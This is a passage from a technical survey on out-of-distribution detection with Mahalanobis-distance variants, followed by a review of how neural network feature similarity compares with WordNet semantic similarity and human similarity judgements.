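Here $m$ is the number of features, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of their variances, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. In the first example, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 3.81 and 0.44. The squared distance of (2, 0) hardly changes, while that of (0, 2) falls from 16 to 9.1. No variance can be zero after this change, and an $\alpha$ of 1 would give Euclidean distance again, apart from a constant factor. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for choosing $\alpha$ from the data to minimise the expected error of the matrix. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses this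 formula to flag unfamiliar objects within a picture. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, instead add a constant to each variance. They found that a value of 1 worked well on all their data sets once they had put the features on a common scale.

Even with plenty of data, Mahalanobis distance can magnify noise in directions with very small variance, because it divides by that variance. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) studies large networks applied to images unlike those they were trained on, where many features go almost unused. Its method keeps only the highest-variance directions, which together hold 95% or 99% of the total variance. This beat both Euclidean and ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

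Discarding the directions in which known images vary least can also remove the evidence that an image is unfamiliar. *MaRS* (2026) reports that, for one pair of microscope-image collections, the outliers stood out mainly in these directions. Researchers cannot tell from known-class images whether they will contain such evidence, because that depends on the unseen classes.

### Directions that all classes share

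Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, asked why the distance works well for outliers such as house numbers but badly for unseen classes that resemble the known ones. They split it into contributions from separate directions:

$$d^2(z, \mu) = \sum_i \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $l_i$ is the deviation along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there. For known-class images, each direction contributes about 1 on average, whether or not it helps to distinguish classes. Suppose 100 directions carry no information about class. Their contributions add up to about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14 from image to image if the features are Gaussian. An unseen class that deviates by three standard deviations in one informative direction adds only 9, which is easily lost in that variation.

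Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The unseen images deviated more than the known ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which still made up much of the total distance.

Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the known-class images together, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

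$$d^2_{\text{rel}}(z, \mu_c) = (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c) - (z - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z - \mu_0)$$

In directions where the classes do not differ, the two terms nearly cancel. In a simulation where known and unseen classes differed along only one direction, the change raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1. The table gives some results on real data.

| Known and unseen classes | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | Top softmax |
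|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| DNA sequences | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained on other images | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained, then trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |

The relative distance helped most with the DNA sequences and with pre-trained networks that had no further training on the known classes. With further training, the ordinary distance did about as well in most tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that this training removes features that do not distinguish the classes. But more training does not always help. On the DNA sequences, the network's accuracy on known classes rose from 82% to 86% between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, while the AUROC of ordinary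 Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53.

The subtraction also means that the accepted region is no longer bounded. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) explains that the covariance of all the data is the sum of the variation within classes and the spread of the class means, and that the means of $C$ classes can spread in at most $C - 1$ directions. The relative distance therefore depends on at most $C - 1$ combinations of features, and an image's features can change by any amount in the remaining directions without changing its score.

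This may explain some poor results in medicine, where there are often few known classes. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested both distances on tissue images with three known classes. The ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.78, while the relative distance had 0.51, about the same as guessing.

### Feature vectors of unequal length

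The Gaussian model also implies that the feature vectors in a class have nearly the same length. The squared length is a sum over many features, and random variations in a long sum tend to average out. For example, with 1,024 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, almost every vector would have a length between 30 and 34.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found much greater variation in the length of feature vectors in several networks, both within classes and between them. A single covariance matrix then fits the classes badly, because it must cover the wide spread of the long vectors, which makes it too loose for the short ones. In the SwinV2-B network, short vectors got small distances whether or not they came from known classes, so the detector accepted many outliers. Images of a single colour often produce short vectors, which explains why Mahalanobis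 distance could fail to reject even a plain black square.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to scale each vector $z$ to length 1, giving $\hat z$, as in the nearest-neighbour method, before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. They tested it on 44 networks trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, with five outlier sets and a threshold that kept 95% of known-class images. Scaling reduced the average share of outliers accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. For relative Mahalanobis distance, which had looked useful in 2021, the share fell from 41.8% to 38.9%. Müller and Hein also tried 17 kinds of artificial image that should be easy to reject. With SwinV2-B, the unscaled distance accepted more than 10% of the images for 10 of the 17 kinds, and the scaled distance did so for none.

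Scaling made three of the 44 networks worse. Two of them were vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, and their training method already produced vectors of similar length. For the larger of the two, the share of outliers accepted rose from 21.0% to 23.9%.

Scaling also helps less with unseen classes that resemble known ones. With SwinV2-B, the scaled distance accepted 1.6% of the plant photographs in one outlier set, but 62% of a set chosen to be hard to distinguish from ImageNet's classes, down from 81% with the unscaled distance.

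### Distances to the other classes

All these scores use only the smallest distance and ignore the distances to the other classes. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that a known-class image tends to be close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, while an outlier's distances are more even. They therefore add the variance of the squared distances across classes to the score:

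$$S(z) = -\min_c d^2(\hat z, \mu_c) + \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\left[d^2(\hat z, \mu_c)\right]$$

A higher score means a more familiar image. Suppose one image has squared distances of 10, 50 and 50 to three classes, and another has 10, 20 and 30. The smallest squared distance is 10 for both, but the variances are 356 and 67. With an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the first image scores 7.8 and the second scores −6.7.

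The explanation relies on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's feature vectors to shrink towards their mean late in training while the class means spread out evenly. In the ideal case, an image's squared distance is 0 to its own class and $K^2$ to each of the other $C - 1$ classes, so the variance of these squared distances is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. Kim and Yoon prove that an outlier's variance is lower if its feature vector does not point too closely towards, or directly away from, any class mean. An unseen class whose features lie among those of a known class does not meet that condition. The fox, for example, would be close to cats and far from every other class, as a cat is.

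On ImageNet, with three networks and five outlier sets, the average AUROC was 0.802 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 0.878 with scaled vectors, and 0.886 with both scaled vectors and the variance. The variance alone reached only 0.599. On CIFAR-100, adding the variance raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.838.

The gain on ImageNet was about 0.012 for two of the networks but only 0.003 for the third, a vision transformer with 768 features. Kim and Yoon point out that a thousand class means can be equally far apart only in a space of at least 999 dimensions.

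The weight $\alpha$ needs tuning, and Kim and Yoon chose it using outlier images. With ResNet-50, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the AUROC on those images from 0.928 to 0.893. A version based on a ratio of distances has no weight to tune and scored slightly higher on that network, 0.884 compared with 0.882.

### The choice of layer

Most of these methods use the second-to-last layer, but Krumpl and colleagues show that the best layer depends on the images. They learned layer weights using Lee and colleagues' method with different outlier sets. Early layers received the most weight for some tissue images, middle layers for surgical video, and late layers for ImageNet. Even for the same ImageNet network, two outlier sets produced different weights. In their benchmark, the weighted combination of layers had an average AUROC of 0.984 on medical images but only 0.544 on ImageNet.

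Their own method, PRISM, avoids choosing a layer and uses no outliers:

1. Average each selected layer's output over the positions in the image, scale the resulting vector to length 1, and join the vectors from all layers into one.
2. Find the 512 directions in which the joined vectors of known-class images vary most.
3. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean within those directions.
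4. Compute the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside them, called the residual.
5. Multiply the two numbers and reject the image if the product is too large.

Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other methods on natural, medical and industrial images. PRISM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.939, followed by Müller and Hein's scaled distance at 0.891. The two scored 0.900 and 0.899 on ImageNet, so nearly all of PRISM's advantage came from other datasets. On medical images, PRISM scored 0.949 and the scaled distance scored 0.841.

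Used alone, the Mahalanobis part of the score did better than the residual part on ImageNet (0.899 against 0.764) but worse on medical images (0.914 against 0.957). This fits the finding in *MaRS* that outliers among microscope images stand out in directions of low variance, and Ren and colleagues' finding that unseen classes of everyday objects do not.

Early layers mostly respond to colour, edges and texture, and medical image datasets often differ in equipment and staining. Part of PRISM's gain on medical images may therefore come from detecting a change in how the images look rather than a new class. Such a gain is useful to a hospital that wants to know when its classifier is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that feature distance tracks semantic similarity.

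### Unfamiliar lesions in mouse livers

Drug developers examine animal tissue under the microscope for signs that a compound is toxic. A classifier can learn common kinds of damage, but rare kinds have too few examples to train on. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a system for mouse liver that labels each pixel as healthy, one of eight known lesions, or unknown. Their data set has 742 slide images from 44 studies, and the test slides came from studies not used in training.

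They left two categories out of training to serve as unseen classes. One was apoptosis, a form of cell death that affects single cells and can resemble two known classes, necrosis and dividing cells. The other was artifacts such as folds, blurring and dark spots. The system uses DINOv2, a large pre-trained image network, which they trained further on the known classes. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures its Mahalanobis distance to the mean of the predicted class. The average distance score was about 1,000 for known classes, 4,400 for apoptosis and 7,200 for artifacts, so apoptosis, which looks more like known tissue than artifacts do, was also closer to it.

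Known lesions vary much more than healthy tissue, so a threshold that suited healthy tissue rejected many known lesions as unknown. Graf and colleagues gave each class its own threshold, set so that every class keeps the same share of the pixels the network assigns to it.

| Result | One threshold | A threshold for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Known lesions rejected as unknown | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| Unseen categories labelled as a known lesion | 0.7% | 10.5% |
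| Unseen categories labelled as healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Healthy tissue flagged as abnormal | 0.32% | 0.35% |

Separate thresholds greatly reduced the rejection of known lesions but led to more false acceptances. The comparison slightly favours separate thresholds on rejections, because they kept 99.6% of known pixels while the single threshold kept 98.6%. Graf and colleagues accept the trade-off because known lesions are more common than unknown ones, and because labelling one lesion as another is less dangerous than missing it. Mahalanobis distance was far better at avoiding missed lesions than scores based on the classifier's outputs. With separate thresholds, the maximum logit score labelled 21% of the unseen pixels as healthy.

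The test of unseen classes used only 78 marked regions, compared with an average of 1,101 for each known class, and covered only two categories in one organ of one species. The system did find some apoptotic cells that the annotators had missed, which a pathologist confirmed.

Graf and colleagues also ran the method on a toxicity study that a pathologist had already assessed. It reproduced the main finding, an increase in fluid-filled spaces inside liver cells as the dose rose. In the low-dose group, it flagged some healthy tissue as unknown because the cells contained little glycogen, a stored sugar, and so looked different from most healthy cells in the training data.

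## Do classes with similar meanings look alike?

Networks compute feature vectors from pixels, so distances between these vectors can reflect meaning only to the extent that classes with similar meanings also look alike. To test whether they do, most researchers measure semantic similarity with WordNet, a database that links English concepts by the relation "is a kind of". A golden retriever is a kind of retriever, a retriever is a kind of sporting dog, and the chain continues up to "entity", the root of the hierarchy. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so every ImageNet class has a place in this hierarchy.

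### Measuring similarity in WordNet

The simplest measure counts the links between two concepts. Orchids and sunflowers are both kinds of flower, so the shortest path goes from orchid up to flower and down to sunflower, which gives a length $d$ of 2. A common formula turns the length into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + d} = \frac{1}{1 + 2} = 0.33$$

Path length counts every link equally, although some links are much larger steps in meaning than others. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) lists the WordNet paths of a golden retriever (level 18, counting "entity" as level 1), a garbage truck (level 12) and a coral reef (level 8). The dog and the truck meet at "whole" on level 4, so the path between them has 14 + 8 = 22 links. The dog and the reef meet at "object" on level 3, so their path has 15 + 5 = 20 links. By path length, the dog is closer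 to the reef than to the truck, because WordNet has many levels for dogs and vehicles and few for landforms.

Wu and Palmer's measure takes these levels into account:

$$s = \frac{2N}{N_1 + N_2}$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the levels of the two concepts and $N$ is the level of their most specific common ancestor. The dog's similarity is 8/30 = 0.27 to the truck and 6/26 = 0.23 to the reef, which reverses the order.

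Other measures use information content, which is higher for narrower concepts. If $p(c)$ is the share of all images that belong to concept $c$, its information content is $I(c) = -\log p(c)$. Jiang and Conrath's distance between $x$ and $y$, whose most specific common ancestor is $a$, is

$$d(x, y) = I(x) + I(y) - 2I(a)$$

If two classes each hold 1% of the images, the distance between them is 3.2 when their common ancestor holds 5% and 8.8 when it holds 80%. The number of links between the classes does not affect this distance.

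### Visual distance in ImageNet

In *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, Deselaers and Ferrari (2011) compared Jiang and Conrath's distance with visual distance in an early version of ImageNet, which had 9.4 million images in 14,791 categories. They summarised each image with a GIST descriptor rather than a neural network. GIST divides the image into a four-by-four grid and records the strength of edges in each cell at several angles and scales. The visual distance between two categories was the average distance from the mean descriptor of one to the images of the other.

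On average, visual distance grew steadily with semantic distance. With whole photographs, it grew slowly at first because related categories, such as dogs and horses, often share a background. It grew faster at large semantic distances because animals and manufactured objects appear in very different surroundings. When Deselaers and Ferrari cropped the photographs to the object, visual distance grew quickly at first and then levelled off. For scale, the semantic distance is 3.9 between carnivores and primates and 9.0 between carnivores and fish. Beyond a distance of about 20, all categories looked about equally different, so an object's appearance is informative mainly about its close relatives.

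These curves are averages over many pairs of categories, so they don't show how far individual pairs depart from the trend. Another experiment by Deselaers and Ferrari suggests that the departures are large. They tested ways of deciding whether two photographs show the same kind of object. The GIST distance between the photographs had an AUROC of 0.674. They then found each photograph's 400 nearest neighbours in ImageNet and compared the neighbours' categories instead. Measuring how often the same categories occurred in both sets raised the AUROC to 0.747, but adding up the WordNet distances between the categories lowered it to 0.638.

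Some categories also look much more consistent than others. Photographs of the Atlantic manta, a large ray, mostly show a dark shape under water. Photographs of grates have little in common, because a grate is defined by its function.

### Correlations on CIFAR-100

Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, measured how well semantic similarity predicts visual similarity for individual pairs of classes. They used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and proceeded in four steps:

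1. Compute five semantic similarities for every pair of classes. Two use path lengths in WordNet, two compare the concepts' sets of ancestors, and one is Jiang and Conrath's.
2. Compute five visual similarities. Three compare pixels and one compares GIST descriptors, each averaged over all pairs of test images from the two classes. The fifth is how often five trained networks confuse the classes.
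3. Scale every measure to run from 0 to 1, and average the five of each kind.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two averages. This is 1 if they put the pairs of classes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The baseline score is 1 for a class paired with itself and 0 for any two different classes, so it indicates only whether two classes are the same.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
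|---|---|
| Semantic and visual similarity | 0.23 |
| Baseline and visual similarity | 0.17 |
| Semantic similarity and network confusions | 0.39 |
| Baseline and network confusions | 0.21 |
| Other four visual measures and network confusions | 0.21 |
| Semantic measures with one another (average) | 0.89 |
| Visual measures with one another (average) | 0.17 |

WordNet helps to predict which different classes look alike, though weakly. The increase in correlation from the baseline's 0.17 to 0.23 understates what WordNet adds. The baseline only separates the 100 of the 10,000 pairs that match a class with itself, and even a visual measure that ranked all 100 first would have a correlation of only about 0.17 with it. Leaving these pairs out would lower the correlation between semantic and visual similarity only slightly, from 0.23 to about 0.21. When Brust and Denzler shuffled the semantic similarities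 among the classes, the correlation disappeared.

The weak result is partly due to the low agreement among the visual measures. Shifting an image by one pixel can greatly change its pixel differences, while a network may classify it as before. Averaging such different measures gives a noisy measure of visual similarity. If all five visual measures captured a single quality imperfectly, which is doubtful, the standard statistical correction for noise would raise 0.23 to about 0.33. The high agreement among the semantic measures is limited evidence of their accuracy, because all five use the same hierarchy and would share any flaw in it.

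The correlation of 0.39 matters more for open-set recognition, because confusions depend on learned features. Brust and Denzler attribute this higher correlation to the network's capacity for abstraction. The networks' confusions also matched WordNet more closely than the other four visual measures did.

### Forests and woodland animals

Semantic and visual similarity disagreed most on three pairs of classes, each made up of "forest" and an animal. WordNet puts forests far from animals, but these animals usually appear against a background that looks like a forest. Brust and Denzler suggest that the disagreement may come from reducing a whole image to one concept. A photograph of a deer among trees is labelled "deer", but a full description of it would have much in common with a description of a photograph labelled "forest". A classifier trained on forests but not deer may accept the deer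 photograph as a forest, since most of the picture is forest.

A photograph's background reveals a lot about the object in it. *How Far Is Too Far?* removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps with background. Six networks still picked the missing object's class out of 1,000 an average of 13% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one by classifier weights, compared with 3% by chance.

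Even so, backgrounds don't account for most of the similarity between classes. Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, trained one AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs and another on versions with everything outside a box around one object made white. The similarities between classes in one network correlated at 0.83 with those in the other.

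### Class vectors from trained networks

Older studies that compared whole classes inside a trained network found a closer match with WordNet. Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2016), in *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics*, averaged the responses of GoogLeNet, an early network, to between 11 and 32 images of each ImageNet class. For each class, they ranked the other 999 by cosine similarity and compared the order with WordNet's. Most rank correlations were between 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.44 to 0.49 depending on the WordNet measure. The 118 dog breeds formed a cluster, and living things were clearly separate from everything else, although neither "dog" nor "living thing" was a training label.

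These figures are higher than Brust and Denzler's partly because averaging removes much of the variation in lighting, pose and background between photographs. An open-set system has to assess a single photograph, so it doesn't get this benefit.

Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between AlexNet's class vectors and Wu and Palmer's similarity. It was 0.70 among living things and 0.41 among manufactured objects, which WordNet often groups by function. The correlation was 0.21 at the first layer and 0.15 at the second, but 0.53 at the fifth. Much of the match therefore comes from what later layers compute from edges and colours. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found a less regular pattern in GoogLeNet, with a mean of 0.36 for the lowest layers, 0.46 for the middle ones and 0.41 for the highest.

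Much of the match comes from differences between broad groups. When Huang and colleagues merged the classes into 19 groups, such as birds and devices, the correlation between groups was 0.65. Within groups, for example between cranes and flamingos, it averaged 0.38. The unseen classes that are hardest to reject usually belong to the same broad group as a known class, so the within-group correlation is more relevant to them.

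### Repetitions with current networks

*How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) is the largest recent comparison, covering 42 convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on ImageNet. It represents each class by its vector of weights in the last layer and compares the cosine similarities between these vectors with WordNet path similarity. The rank correlations range from 0.08 for MobileViT-small, a network designed for phones, to 0.375 for VGG19, with 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for the transformer Swin-B. VGG19's correlation means that the two similarity measures rank two pairs of classes in the same order about 63% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance.

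These numbers are lower than the older ones, but the methods differ too much to conclude that newer networks match meaning less closely. Filus and Domańska ranked all pairs of classes together instead of each class's neighbours separately, and used weights instead of responses to images. Among the networks they compared, higher accuracy did not reliably come with a closer match to WordNet. VGG19, for example, is among the oldest of the 42 networks and has modest accuracy, although Filus and Domańska note that its unusual final layers may explain its score. More accurate transformers tended to match WordNet better, while for convolutional networks the relationship was slightly negative.

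In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) followed six networks through training on 100 ImageNet classes. The match with WordNet rose steeply during roughly the first 25 passes through the data and then fell slightly, while accuracy kept improving for much longer. AlexNet had shown a similar pattern. Its correlation with WordNet was 0.60 after one pass, when it classified only 9% of images correctly, and 0.56 when fully trained. Filus and Żarski suggest that later training may push similar classes apart to reduce confusion between them, or that the networks may pick up relations that WordNet leaves out.

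Networks can match WordNet without being trained on class labels. Filus and colleagues linked the classes of a 100-class data set to their most similar neighbours and measured the average depth of the linked classes' common ancestors in WordNet, where greater depth means a closer relationship. The average depth was between 7.1 and 7.6 for eight networks trained on labels, 7.7 for DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and 7.8 for CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Links based on WordNet itself gave 8.5.

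*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that CLIP's image vectors violate the WordNet hierarchy at a rate of 3%, compared with 33% for a randomly shuffled hierarchy. For an untrained network with random weights, the rates were 28% and 57%. Some of the agreement is therefore present in the images before any training, but training adds a great deal.

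### The features, the taxonomy or the label?

A low correlation could mean that features don't reflect meaning, that WordNet measures similarity in meaning poorly, or that a single label describes an image poorly. The nearest neighbours of particular classes provide evidence for all three.

In some cases, the taxonomy is a weaker guide to similarity in meaning than the network. Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, compared the nearest classes by GoogLeNet's outputs with the nearest by WordNet paths. The network's nearest classes to "mushroom" were all fungi, such as bolete and agaric, while WordNet's were vegetables, including cucumber and broccoli. For "red wine", the network gave wine bottle and goblet, and WordNet gave eggnog, menu and meat loaf. Filus and Domańska found that WordNet's nearest class to "ski" was "lighter", whereas the five networks they listed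 all gave "snowmobile". Skis and snowmobiles are related by use, although neither is a kind of the other. Human similarity judgements can capture this sort of relation in meaning.

Faulty labels also lower the correlation. ImageNet's "tiger cat" is supposed to be a domestic cat, but Filus and Domańska found many tigers among its training photographs, so placing the class near "tiger" is consistent with the data. Other links come from objects that appear in the same pictures, like the deer and the forest. Several networks placed "scuba diver" among the five classes nearest to "tiger shark", and Filus and colleagues found a link between coral reefs and the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them.

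Some classes have similar features even though their meanings are unrelated. Filus and colleagues found that one network linked toucans to green mambas, probably because both have green markings, and robins to stages, perhaps because both appear against the sky and some instruments look like branches. A better taxonomy would still not place robins near stages. An open-set system trained on only one class in such a pair might accept the other, and its designers could not predict this from the classes' meanings.

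All the networks trained on labels in these studies had learned to recognise the classes that the researchers compared. A network gets no such training on unseen classes, and an experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that this matters. They retrained AlexNet to sort 866 kinds of object into two groups, living things and manufactured objects. The network's final layers still separated the two groups, but the finer structure within each group almost disappeared.

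## Do distances between learned features match human judgements of similarity?

A taxonomy leaves out relations that people notice, such as the one between skis and snowmobiles. Human similarity judgements include these relations, but people judge photographs partly by how the pictures look, so their answers mix visual and semantic similarity.

### Ratings of pairs

The simplest method is to show people two pictures and ask them to rate how similar they are. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) used six sets of 120 photographs. More than 1,200 people rated pairs within each set from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"), with ten ratings for every pair.

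For the network's similarity between images $i$ and $j$, Peterson and colleagues multiplied the two feature vectors entry by entry and added up the results. They then tried giving each feature $k$ a weight $w_k$, fitted to the human ratings:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

The table shows the share of the variation in human ratings explained by VGG, the best of the networks tested. "New pairs" may include images from the pairs used for fitting, while "new images" were not in any of those pairs.

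| Photographs | Reliability of human ratings | No weights | Weights, new images | Weights, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixed objects | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The weighted features seem to match human ratings almost as well as the reliability of the ratings allows, but most of the figures for new images, which are a fairer test, are much lower. Weights fitted to animals also did poorly on fruits, where they explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 27% for unweighted features. The network's features therefore contain much of the information that people use, but people weight it differently for different kinds of object. Euclidean distance gave almost the same results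 as the unweighted products.

Peterson and colleagues also grouped the animals by similarity. The human ratings produced clear clusters and a sensible family tree, while the network's unweighted similarities produced neither. For example, the network's groups mixed primates with four-legged animals, and small land animals with sea creatures.

### The odd one out of three

People use rating scales differently, so many researchers now show three pictures and ask which is least like the other two. The largest collection of such answers uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. To score a network, researchers compute the similarity between the feature vectors for each pair of pictures. If the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for dog and candelabra, and 0.2 for cat and candelabra, then cat and dog are the closest pair and the candelabra is the odd one out. The network's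 score is the share of triplets on which its odd one out matches a person's choice.

Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. No method can reach 100%, because people disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. The ceiling calculated for the data set is 67.2%, based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used this test to find out what makes a network agree with people. They varied one factor at a time where they could:

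- **Scale and architecture** had almost no effect. Larger networks did not agree with people more, and the correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its odd-one-out score was only 0.10.
- **The training objective** had a large effect. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives had clearly different scores.
- **The training data** also mattered. Networks trained on captioned images, or on a labelled collection far larger than ImageNet, agreed with people best once a fitted linear transformation had adjusted their features.

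With that transformation, the best networks reached 60% to 61.5%. Their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but size made little difference to the result, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap. Agreement also varied by subject, with the networks representing food and animals well but objects related to sport or royalty poorly.

Later work also finds that a network can do well on accuracy and badly on agreement with people, or the reverse. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measures both on silhouettes, by whether a network names the object correctly and whether it gives the most common answer among ten people.

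### Broad categories and fine distinctions

An average over random triplets does not show which kinds of similarity a network gets wrong. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, therefore collected a new data set, Levels, from 473 people. It has three kinds of triplet:

- **Coarse** triplets show three different categories.
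- **Fine** triplets show three images from one category.
- **Class-boundary** triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

The table gives the share of triplets on which each network matched the majority of people. The last row shows how often one person matched the majority of the others. A network can exceed this figure, because a majority is more predictable than a single person.

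| Network | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet labels | 35% | 41% | 94% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 46% | 50% | 92% |
| SigLIP, trained on captioned images | 47% | 53% | 82% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57% | 58% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 multimodal model | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| ViT-L after further training on human-like judgements | 69% | 60% | 94% |
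| One person | 62% | 66% | 89% |

ViT-L separated ImageNet's classes better than a typical person but was barely above chance on coarse triplets. Smaller versions of the same network did slightly better on the triplets, at 36% and 40%. Training on labels does not require dogs to be closer to fish than to furniture. The low score may also be partly due to measuring similarity with the unscaled dot product of the feature vectors. The 2022 study found that cosine similarity nearly always did as well as the dot product or better.

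The further training in the table uses AligNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted the features of a large SigLIP network to fit the THINGS answers, used the adjusted network to label ten million ImageNet triplets, and trained other networks to reproduce its similarities. This raised ViT-L's coarse score by 33 percentage points. Training ViT-L to copy the unadjusted SigLIP network raised it by 22 points. Much of the gain therefore came from what SigLIP had already learned.

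Before this training, a similar but smaller network, ViT-B, placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they shared colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards closer to other animals. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that when shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision networks pick the cat, because of background colour and texture.

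*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six large vision networks with three sets of human judgements. As in earlier tests, agreement was generally lower for broad semantic similarity than for finer visual similarity.

### Texture or shape?

The clearest test of whether low-level features outweigh concepts is to make them conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant in one image. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the image "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%, and its top three answers included no kind of cat. People mostly go by shape in such tests.

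Researchers summarise the results as a shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images that a network labels by shape, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number it labels by texture. If a network labels 30 of 200 images by shape, 70 by texture and 100 as something else, its shape bias is 0.3. The measure excludes the other 100 images, so a network that labels most images by neither shape nor texture can still have a high shape bias.

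The bias depends heavily on training. Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, and it learned to rely on shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann and Chen (2019) cropped training photographs less severely and added blur, noise and colour changes, which led networks to classify most conflicting images by shape. Hermann and Chen could also recover an object's shape from the inner layers of networks that classified by texture, so the features contained information about shape that had little influence on the label.

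More recent work disputes that ordinary networks rely mainly on texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the "texture" in some test images includes recognisable outlines of the object that supplied it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour instead of using images with conflicting cues. They found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape (the form of small parts rather than the whole object), and that newer architectures and training methods greatly reduce this reliance. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

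The older finding still holds in some settings. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that when shape and texture conflicted in images made from a small version of ImageNet, standard networks relied mostly on texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied more on shape. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models combining vision and language are more shape-biased than the vision networks inside them, and that prompts can shift this bias.

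A strong texture bias thus results from particular training and is not a fixed property of neural networks. Relying on shape would not prove that a network has learned concepts, though, since shape is also a visual property, and different kinds of animal, such as dolphins and sharks, can have much the same shape.

### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

All these comparisons assume that the distance between two feature vectors means something. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that for some models it does not. They study a simple recommender system, in which a matrix $X$ records which items each user has chosen. Training finds matrices $A$ and $B$ that minimise

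$$\lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert^2$$

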